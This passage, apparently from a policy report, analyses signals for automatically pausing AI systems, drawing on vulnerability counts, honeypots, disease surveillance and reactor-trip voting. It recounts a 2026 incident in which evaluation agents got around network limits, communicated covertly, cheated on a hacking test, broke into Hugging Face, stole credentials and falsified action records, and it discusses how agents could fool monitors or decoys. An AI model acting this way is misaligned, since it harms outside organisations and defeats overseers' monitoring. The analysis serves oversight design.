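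Lists of exploited flaws are more reliable but slower. VulnCheck and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, each keep one and add a flaw only when there is evidence that somebody has used it in an attack. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its listing by VulnCheck in the first half of 2026. On 4 December, more than three weeks after the first attacks on the OpenEMR decoys, CISA's list still contained none of the flaws involved.

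Companies' status pages and users' complaints can reveal an outage within minutes, but most outages have ordinary causes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Although there was no attacker, a trigger based on outages would probably have paused AI services that day, while technicians were repairing machines.

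### What a trigger would have done in 2026

Software flaws receive a number in a public register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Attackers had exploited 1,363 of the 100,222 flaws, about 1.4 per cent.

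Monthly figures come from Google, as reported by Greig (2026), in *Google*. New flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Four plausible triggers would have behaved very differently:

| Trigger | Reading in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new flaws in a month | Above 10,000 in July and August | Pause in July |
| Twice the previous year's total (96,300) | 97,664 on 14 November, by CVE.ICU's count | Pause by mid-November |
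| Exploited share of 2.7%, its peak in late 2023 | About 1.4% | No pause |
| Twice the monthly number of exploited flaws in the first half of the year (165) | Roughly 190 a month from July to mid-November | Pause in the second half of the year |

A pause based on the number of new flaws would have been a mistake. Much of the increase came from researchers finding flaws so that others could fix them, and a pause would have stopped that work while leaving every published flaw open to attack. The register has also grown because more organisations are now allowed to issue entries, according to Zero Day Clock. A threshold based on a forecast would have been no better. In late September experts projected 96,000 new flaws for the whole year, and VulnCheck's count passed that within seven weeks.

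A trigger based on the exploited share would have caused no false alarm, but it could miss a real emergency. If new flaws and exploited flaws both double, the share stays the same even though attackers are using twice as many flaws. This may have happened in 2026. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If VulnCheck counted the same way afterwards, another 868 followed in four and a half months, so the monthly number more than doubled while the share barely changed. The share also lags, because attackers may not exploit a flaw until months after it enters the register.

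The number of exploited flaws tracks the harm most closely, but it varies by source. For January to August, Google counted 141, while Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, counted 674. VulnCheck's number can rise just because a new organisation starts reporting to it, as CrowdSec did in 2025. Counting only the flaws rated most severe would not help much, because 61 per cent of exploited flaws had lower ratings.

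None of these numbers measures the effect of AI alone. Attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity also found that attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, similar to earlier years. That data ends in June, before the sharpest growth.

### Emergency-room counts and the EARS method

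Public health agencies have used automatic alarms for decades. In syndromic surveillance, software sorts emergency-room visits by symptoms, such as fever or rash, and looks for unusual daily counts. It can raise an alarm before a laboratory identifies the disease.

Many US health departments have used the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It came into wide use after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when agencies wanted a method that did not need years of past data. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, describe its C2 algorithm, which works as follows:

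1. Set aside the two days before today, so that a growing outbreak does not raise the baseline.
2. Take the counts from the seven days before those, and calculate their average and standard deviation.
3. Subtract the average from today's count, and divide the result by the standard deviation.
4. Raise an alert if the answer is above 3.

Suppose an emergency room had 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5 and 5 fever patients on the seven baseline days. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.29, so the threshold is 5 + 3 × 1.29 = 8.9, and it would take nine patients today to raise an alert. If the day with three patients had instead had 12, the average would be 6.3 and the standard deviation 2.7, and an alert would take 15 patients. One busy day can therefore make the system much less sensitive for a week.

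*Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) tested C2 on artificial counts with outbreaks added. C2 detected 71 per cent of the outbreaks. In data without outbreaks, it gave a false alarm on 2.8 per cent of days, or about ten times a year for each series of counts. If the counts followed a bell curve with a known average, a threshold of 3 would give a false alarm on only 0.13 per cent of days. Real counts are more erratic, and seven days are too few to measure their normal variation well.

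Reducing the false alarms can be very costly. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compared C2 with a method that estimates, for each day, whether the data come from a normal period or an outbreak. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* gives these results for 64 small outbreaks:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks caught | Average delay for those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
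| C2 | 4.5% | 86% | 6.0 days |
| C2, stricter threshold | 0.8% | 11% | 3.0 days |
| Hidden Markov model, 14-day version | 0.8% | 94% | 7.3 days |

C2's average delay is shorter at the stricter threshold only because the average covers just the seven outbreaks that it still caught. If each missed outbreak counts as a 28-day delay, the average rises from 9.1 days at the looser threshold to 25.3 at the stricter one. The hidden Markov model did much better at the same false-alarm rate, so a regulator should not judge this type of signal by its simplest algorithm.

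Tokars and colleagues also improved C2 without adding alerts. They used a 28-day baseline, adjusted for the total number of visits, and set a minimum standard deviation of 1. With alerts on 1 per cent of days, the modified C2 detected 65 per cent of artificial increases in hospital emergency room data, up from 40 per cent. In military clinic data, where they also separated weekdays from weekends, detection rose from 41 to 82 per cent.

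Even at 1 per cent, a large network produces many alerts. The hospital data covered 340 emergency rooms and about 1,200 separate series of counts, which would produce about 12 alerts a day. Burkom, Coberly and colleagues (2014) point out that health departments leave many of their alerts uninvestigated, so in real data it is hard to tell which ones were false. With an automatic pause, nobody could ignore a weak alert or wait another day, as an epidemiologist can.

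### Sewage and air samples

Laboratories can look for a disease before patients reach a hospital by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. They search for known pathogens, or for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week. This can pick up infections in people who never see a doctor, and might reveal a new virus. But collecting, transporting and sequencing the samples takes time. If infections double every three days and a result takes six days, infections will have quadrupled between sampling and the result.

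The US BioWatch programme, which began in 2003, samples the air in more than 30 metropolitan areas for biological agents that could be used in an attack. Staff typically collect the filters once a day and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of a short list of pathogens. Results are available roughly 12 to 36 hours after a release, before most patients would fall ill. However, the tests could miss a new pathogen that does not match the list.

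US government auditors counted 149 positive results from BioWatch between 2003 and 2014, about one a month, and none came from an attack. Most were real detections of bacteria that live naturally in the environment, or of close relatives of the listed pathogens, rather than laboratory errors. Officials reviewed each result before acting, so the false alarms mainly took up their time. A rule that paused AI after every positive would have caused 149 needless pauses.

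### Linking harm to an AI system

The best evidence that AI took part in an attack is usually in the AI company's own records. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, in which AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that Anthropic could see the wider campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude. Anthropic says it still needed about ten days to map the operation, and that it banned accounts as it found them.

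A signal loses its main advantage, independence from AI companies, if confirming it requires the companies' records. Those records may also be incomplete. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe attackers who used both OpenAI's models and Claude against the Mexican government, so neither company had a complete record of the attack. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no records with a provider.

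Defenders can instead look for traces of AI at the target. Palisade Research, a non-profit group, built a decoy containing hidden instructions that a language model might obey but a person or a simple program would not. The group's paper, *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), reports that AI agents in its tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so speed alone can rule out a person but not a simple script.

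By early 2026 the decoy had recorded over 21 million connection attempts. Palisade identified 14 possible AI agents and confirmed three with both methods. Even one false detection per million attempts would have produced 21 false detections, seven times the number of confirmed agents. The count may be low partly because of where the decoy was, since most of its visitors were probably scanning for easy targets.

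To pause the right service, an authority would also need to know which model was attacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoys that give an intruder what look like passwords only after it writes something, such as a note explaining a change. Models differ in wording and in the details they include. The researchers combined these differences with the names that agents gave for themselves, and identified the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. The writing still helped identify the model when they told agents to give a false name.

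A 90 per cent success rate is useful to an investigator but poor for an automatic pause, because one identification in ten would be wrong. The method also matches writing to the most similar known model, so it could misidentify an unknown model as a known one. Outside the laboratory, identification has sometimes depended on attackers' mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign that the security firm Palo Alto Networks traced to the Chinese model DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally exposed the logs.

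Even correctly identifying the agent does not show whether a person was directing it, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues call an unsolved problem. If a criminal directed the agent, blocking one account may be enough, but an agent acting on its own might require a much wider response. Attribution can also be slow. OpenAI took days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

The meaning of "caused by AI" can also be unclear. Greig describes a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust that an AI research agent found on its own. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups had started within the week. The agent's discovery made those attacks possible, but it also allowed customers to fix the flaw.

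Tracing a disease outbreak to AI use is even harder. A pathogen's genome may show signs of engineering, but not whether its maker consulted a chatbot. To find that out, investigators would have to identify the person and then obtain their computer or the AI company's records. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it holds responsible.

### Harm that a pause would not stop

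Such a signal may cross its threshold only after AI has stopped contributing to the harm. If somebody used a model to help make a pathogen, they may have received the advice months before patients reach hospital, and shutting the model down would not slow the infection. A shutdown could prevent the same person from getting help with a second release, but it could also interrupt scientists using AI to analyse the pathogen or develop a treatment.

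A pause is more useful during a cyberattack that depends on a running model, because each further step needs another request. But it does not undo earlier steps. One intruder in VulnCheck's decoys stole a database password and left a test file on the server within four minutes, and cutting off any AI tools the intruder may have been using would not have made the password secret again.

### Pauses that disarm the defenders

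Security teams also use AI to sort alerts and isolate infected machines. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an exercise in which an AI assistant cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts that people had to review. If a pause switched off such an assistant and the response time went back to eight hours, intruders would have an extra six and a half hours per incident. Attackers with open-weight models would still have their own AI during the pause.

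An attacker could therefore try to cause a pause on purpose. The easiest way would be to flood decoys, which nobody defends, with attacks until the count crossed the threshold, and then strike the real target. The OpenEMR spike suggests that this could take few machines. Finding the decoys may not be difficult. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI attack tool that identified common decoys in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions described the clues, compared with 19 per cent without them. An attacker who wanted to avoid a pause could use the same ability to stay away from decoys.

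A rule could exempt hospitals, utilities and security firms from the pause. Attackers would then have more reason to steal their accounts, and the provider would need an up-to-date list of exempt organisations before the emergency. Counting separate organisations under attack, instead of individual attacks, would make a false surge harder to create. Attackers can still reach many organisations at once, though, and AI agents make that easier.

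### Trigger or confirmation

Most of these signals are better suited to confirming an emergency than to starting a pause. If a company's monitor has already stopped a group of agents for an hour, and the agents' logged connections match attacks on outside decoys, that would be a strong reason to extend the pause. The match would identify the source of the attacks, which a rise in attacks alone cannot do. Only decoy records, scanning data and outage reports could arrive in time. Lists of exploited flaws and hospital counts would be more useful months later, for checking whether the thresholds were sensible.

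A normal reading should count for much less than an alarming one. Decoys that have never recorded attacks on three quarters of exploited flaws could easily miss a runaway agent too, so a lack of recorded attacks would be a weak reason to end a pause early.

Decoys could serve as an automatic trigger in one narrow setting, an AI company's own cluster. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys around things a runaway agent would need, such as chips, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A company could plant a fake password in its cluster and suspend any agent that tried to use it. No legitimate task would require that password, so false alarms should be rare, and the attempt would identify which agent to stop. However, the company would have to keep the decoy realistic, and the signal would lack the independence from AI companies that made outside signals attractive.

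## What the signals showed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got past the limits on their network access, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws it is given. Both companies later published dated records, so readers can check when each signal appeared and how people responded.

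About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for METR and the research group Redwood Research. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

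### The record of warnings

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The last column shows time relative to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server.

| Date | Event | Response | Time from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised messages and internet access | No stop reported | 45 days before |
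| 27 June | A security tool detects network scanning | Staff investigate and let the evaluation continue | About 14 days before |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, then an alert | OpenAI replaces the affected server and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July | 5 days before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No alert reported | 3 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents carry out the main intrusion | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July | – |
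| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data was affected | 5 days after |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual identity-related calls, which concern logins and permissions | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluations five and a half hours later | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Matching credentials link the two companies' investigations | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation | 9 days after |

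### Two early warnings that led to no stop

The message board was on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. A rule to pause any run in which an agent made a forbidden internet connection could have triggered a pause in late May. The messages alone would not have set off an alarm for unauthorised access, because the agents posted them with a login that OpenAI had given them.

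Much of the activity in May took place during training, so the rule would have interrupted the development of one model and could also have affected the next. OpenAI began training the highly persistent model on 11 June, with access to the same server and the messages left there, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. A pause that lasted until engineers had removed the board might therefore have prevented some of the behaviour from developing, but an hour-long pause would have changed little.

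By 27 June, an alert had correctly flagged the scanning, and responders had traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. An automatic pause rule would have halted it two weeks before the breach, but a day after agents had gained administrator access to the package server.

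The rule would also have stopped legitimate tests, because these evaluations ask models to hack, and scanning a network is an ordinary step in hacking. A narrower rule could pause the run only when a scan reaches machines other than the one the agent is supposed to attack.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons for letting the evaluation continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Time pressure may have played a part. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. Nobody has shown that this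 pressure affected the decision on 27 June.

### A pause that ended too early

The agents' activity caused the package server to fail late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. After finding that agents had administrator access, responders took the server offline and replaced it, and OpenAI paused a number of evaluations. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and at 00:06 an agent reached the internet through the new server.

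An automatic pause triggered by the outage would have added little, since the outage itself interrupted the agents and people acted within a day. An alarm on the server's traffic could have gone off earlier, but pausing the server would have interrupted other research jobs that needed software from it.

A stricter condition for restarting would have helped more. Engineers had fixed the flaw they knew about, but the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board that responders had identified on 27 June. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server had failed. If a rule had kept the evaluations paused until somebody explained those attempts, the agents might not have started on 7 July. The longer pause would have delayed cybersecurity tests without affecting any customer.

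### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's record contains no alert between the renewed internet access on 8 July and the alarm on 19 July, eleven and a half days later. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place during that time. Unlike in May and June, OpenAI's main failure in July was in detection.

Computing use and the number of active agents would probably have looked normal, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these evaluations. If 20,000 were running, the 1,200 on the message board would have been 6 per cent of them, and every one belonged to an authorised job. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. Those findings were a reason to isolate the models better, but they could not show when an attack had started.

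Blocked connections would have been a more useful signal. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. A rule that paused an agent after one blocked attempt would have stopped this agent before it reached the internet. But other agents had already found a route to the internet, so the rule would have had to pause the whole evaluation after several blocked attempts, which would also have interrupted agents that had broken no rules.

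The package server's storage might have given the strongest numerical signal. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A copy of the relevant part, made on 20 July, held about 20 million entries, including 1.2 million that carried messages or pieces of files. After a first inspection of the remaining entries, Wijk and colleagues judged that less than 5 per cent of them came from legitimate use. If so, the total was more than 20 times what ordinary use would have produced. An alarm set at five times the normal level could have detected that if the baseline reflected only ordinary use. Agents had misused the earlier server since May, so a baseline from June could have made the misuse look normal.

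Something close to a partial pause occurred during the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI analysis had ranked as the board's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity fell, but over the next 24 hours the remaining agents collected more credentials, copied a private test file and downloaded source code. Stopping only the most active agents would therefore not have been enough, because the others could still use the group's shared access and tools.

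### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
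| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring internal systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data and cleaning up |

The daily count of agents' actions fell by 70 per cent on 10 July, the day an agent found working Hugging Face credentials. A limit on daily growth would not have triggered that day, and a threshold of 5,000 actions would have triggered only on 11 July, during the intrusion. Hugging Face could not have used this count at the time, because it recovered the actions afterwards from the agents' logs on an outside machine and compared them with its own records, according to a company statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

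Several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted during the attack, but nobody connected the signals or raised their priority in time, according to noze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the eventual detection to an AI system that correlated such signals. Nearly 58 hours, including most of a weekend, passed between the first loss of data and the last recorded action. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

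An automatic rule could have disconnected the servers that process datasets at the first serious alert. That might have saved most of those 58 hours, but it would also have interrupted the service for users who had done nothing wrong. It is unclear which alert would have counted as serious, since the company's tools had ranked these signals too low.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, too late to limit it. The company did not know which model was responsible, so it could not say which service to pause. Even so, if OpenAI had paused its cyber evaluations that day until it had checked them, its agents could not have used those evaluations to attack OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. But a general rule requiring such pauses after a disclosure would have stopped similar tests at every AI company, since the attack could have come from any of them.

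### The alert that revealed the attack

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool detected the unusual identity-related calls. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and at 15:59 they took full control of one of the machines their test environment ran on. Responders did act on this alarm, but they began stopping the evaluations only at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after it.

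An immediate stop would have come 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. However, the alert pointed to accounts on the package server, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later, so an automatic rule could have disconnected the server at 12:03 but could not yet have singled out the evaluation. The stolen secrets also included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm, so a longer delay might have let the agents interfere with later alerts.

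The activity that triggered the alert was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its own role in the break-in only because responders then found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Without the separate incident behind the alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role.

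OpenAI eventually stopped much more than the one evaluation that staff had declined to pause in June. By 23 July, it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Pausing the evaluation on 27 June would have been far less disruptive, although nobody could have known then how much it would prevent.

### Whether later monitoring would have caught it

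OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by August would have caught the first relevant activity and sent an urgent alert to its on-call security staff "more than a day" before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board, and others recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Because agents reached the internet early on 8 July, the monitor could have taken two days to react and still given a day's warning.

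A single day's warning would not have prevented all the harm. By 04:38 on 10 July, agents had broken into another organisation's test application, which ran on machines rented from the cloud company Modal. OpenAI dates the break-in to 08:30 on 9 July, while noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline gives 04:01. A page to staff at the first internet access would have come before either time.

Paging staff also prevents nothing unless they act. On 19 July they took five and a half hours to start stopping the evaluations, and at that speed a page one day ahead would have left more than 18 hours to spare. But on 27 June, staff already knew that agents were communicating without permission and let the evaluation continue. The claim therefore depends on OpenAI's newer rule that staff should pause unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

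OpenAI also made its claim after it knew what to look for. It had improved its searches of past runs for this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight", and it may have used the same knowledge to improve its live monitors. A monitor tuned on one incident should detect that incident, so its success would be weak evidence that it could detect a different one. OpenAI has not reported how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged during the same weeks.

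Incidents that were not used in the tuning would be a better test. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's experiment with an automatic reviewer is also useful, because customers could already use the reviewer when the attack happened. The reviewer checks certain risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on recorded runs from the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

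Any such monitor depends on accurate transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified the record of at least one action. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both accounts can be right only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. An automatic pause trigger would rely on the same material, so agents that knew about it might try to fool it too.

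### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all their data dates from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, how effective its safeguards were or how well it responded. The record of warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its claim about later monitoring.

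The investigators' evidence on the agents' behaviour is stronger but incomplete. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They estimate that these transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the message board. They had to reconstruct the times of individual actions and could not run the research model themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators used AI agents to do most of the reading. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice.

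OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. To test OpenAI's claim of more than a day's warning, an outsider would need to run the monitor on the original transcripts and on a large sample from evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

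## Requiring several signals to agree, as nuclear reactors do

Several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted during the July attack, but ranked each signal too low for anyone to act on it. A rule that requires two signals to agree can use weaker evidence from each one, because unrelated false alarms seldom coincide. Engineers call this coincidence voting, where the system acts only if at least k of n sensors raise an alarm. Nuclear reactors have used it for decades, and US government records show how often it fails.

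### From a sensor to the control rods

A reactor protection system shuts down ("trips") a reactor by dropping control rods into its core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the system in reactors designed by the company Combustion Engineering. For high pressure in the cooling water, it works as follows:

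1. Four sensors measure the pressure, and each feeds a separate channel. The reactor's ordinary controls use other sensors, so a fault in the controls does not affect these readings.
2. Each channel compares its reading with a setpoint (the nuclear term for a threshold) of 2,400 pounds per square inch. Operators get an early warning at 2,350.
3. A channel that reaches the setpoint cuts the current to its relays, which are electrically controlled switches. Six circuits, one for each possible pair of channels, check whether both channels in the pair have done so.
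4. If any pair agrees, circuit breakers open and cut the power to the magnets that hold up the control rods.
5. The rods fall into the core.

Every step works by removing current, so a complete loss of power to the protection system also drops the rods. If only one of its four power supplies fails, half the breakers open but the others hold, and the rods do not drop. A single further alarm in the affected circuits is then enough to trip the reactor.

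The setpoint for reactor power stays about 10 percentage points above the current power. It falls automatically as power drops, but rises only when an operator presses a button. A baseline for AI activity could work the same way, rising only when somebody approves the increase.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of n channels has a probability f of giving a false alarm, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of them do so together is

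false-trip rate = Σ C(n, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i channels from n. For two out of four, this gives

false-trip rate = 6f²(1 − f)² + 4f³(1 − f) + f⁴

If f is 1 per cent, the result is about 0.06 per cent.

The system misses an emergency when fewer than k channels still work, which means that at least n − k + 1 have failed. In a two-out-of-four system, three channels have to fail. If each fails with probability q,

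miss rate = 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

With q also at 1 per cent, the system misses about 4 emergencies in a million. Other voting rules give these results:

| Alarms needed | False-trip rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

Compared with using a single sensor, requiring two sensors out of two to agree almost eliminates false trips but doubles the misses. Voting reduces both kinds of error only when there are more sensors than the number that must agree.

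### Testing one channel while the others stay in service

A two-out-of-three system tolerates one faulty channel of either kind. The fourth channel is mainly for testing and repairs. To test a channel while the reactor is running, technicians first turn a key that bypasses it, leaving the other three as a two-out-of-three system. They then feed in an artificial signal and vary it until the channel raises an alarm. The plant keeps only one key for each type of trip, so nobody can bypass two channels at once. Operators also regularly compare the four readings, since one that differs from the rest suggests a faulty sensor.

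At some plants, technicians instead put the channel under test into its alarm state, so one more alarm trips the reactor. With the same 1 per cent error rates, the false-trip rate rises about fifty-fold during the test, from 0.06 to 3 per cent.

Most false trips in practice come from such tests. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012) found 383 reactor trips in NRC event reports from January 2007 to July 2012 and analysed 96 that a better design or process might have prevented. The protection system itself caused 16 of the 96, 15 of them during testing or maintenance. At the Braidwood 2 reactor in 2009, for example, one channel was in its alarm state for a test when another had a momentary spike, and the two together tripped the reactor. The United States had 104 reactors at the time, so 15 trips amount to roughly one per reactor every 38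 years.

In five of the 16 cases, part of the system had already been in its alarm state without anyone knowing. An AI rule that requires two alarms would have the same weakness, because if one signal were stuck in alarm, only one more would be needed to trigger a pause.

### Common-cause failure

The figure of 4 misses in a million assumes that channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several at once, such as a manufacturing defect in all four sensors. In a simple model, a fraction β of each channel's failures affects every channel:

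miss rate ≈ βq + 4((1 − β)q)³

If β is 5 per cent and q is 1 per cent, shared failures cause 5 misses in 10,000 and independent ones about 3 in a million. The total miss rate is over 100 times what it would be if all failures were independent. Adding more channels of the same type would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable them too. Sharing has much less effect on false trips. If 5 per cent of false alarms were shared, the false-trip rate would rise only from 0.06 to 0.10 per cent.

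Estimates from operating reactors show the same pattern. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) examined the protection systems of US reactors designed by Westinghouse, which never failed in 1,845 unplanned trips from 1984 to 1995. That record alone is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 1 in 600, so the researchers also built a model from failures of individual parts. Assuming that operators did not trip the reactor by hand, the model gave an average failure rate of about 1 in 45,000, and common-cause failures accounted for about 95 per cent of that rate.

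In the model, for example, a single component that compares a reading with its setpoint fails about 7.5 times in 10,000 demands. If failures were independent, three or more out of four such components would fail together less than twice in a billion demands. Eide and colleagues put the rate of shared failures of this type at 12 in a million, about 7,000 times as high.

Wierman, Beck and colleagues (2001) repeated the analysis for Combustion Engineering's reactors in another *Reliability Study*. According to the NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, the failure rate was between 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 155,000, and common causes accounted for about 99 per cent of it. The summary also reports that, across all reactor designs, wear and parts outside their specifications caused 80 per cent of shared failures, design and manufacturing 7 per cent, and human error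 6 per cent. Most of these faults had only degraded the equipment. In Combustion Engineering's reactors, staff found nearly all component failures through tests and routine inspections, and real trips revealed only two.

### The failures at Salem

On 25 February 1983, the protection system at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey correctly detected low water in a steam generator and sent a trip signal. Either of two circuit breakers could have shut down the reactor by opening, according to an NRC analysis, but neither opened. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* reports that operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, using a different device in the same breakers.

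The same thing had happened three days earlier. Operators had also tripped the reactor by hand that time, without realising that the breakers had failed to respond to an automatic signal, although control room data showed it. They then restarted it with the fault still present. Until that month, no US commercial reactor had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal, according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*. The Salem reactor was running at low power on both occasions and was not damaged. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined the owners $850,000, a record at the time.

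The owners blamed poor maintenance of the breakers, according to an NRC letter. Both breakers were of the same type, so the second offered little protection against a fault of that kind. The NRC had received earlier reports of only one breaker in a pair failing. Such a failure can be the first sign of a fault that both breakers share, but it is easy to dismiss because the other breaker can still shut down the reactor.

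After Salem, reactors of this type began to use the breakers' second device automatically as well. The NRC later required some plants to add a separate shutdown system. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that system cuts power to the rods at a different point if the pressure reaches 2,450 pounds per square inch, slightly above the main setpoint.

Voting among sensors would not have prevented the failure at Salem, because the fault was in the shutdown mechanism. An AI pause would have the same problem if every signal triggered the same shutdown command and a runaway agent could block it.

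### Copies of one sensor or different kinds of evidence

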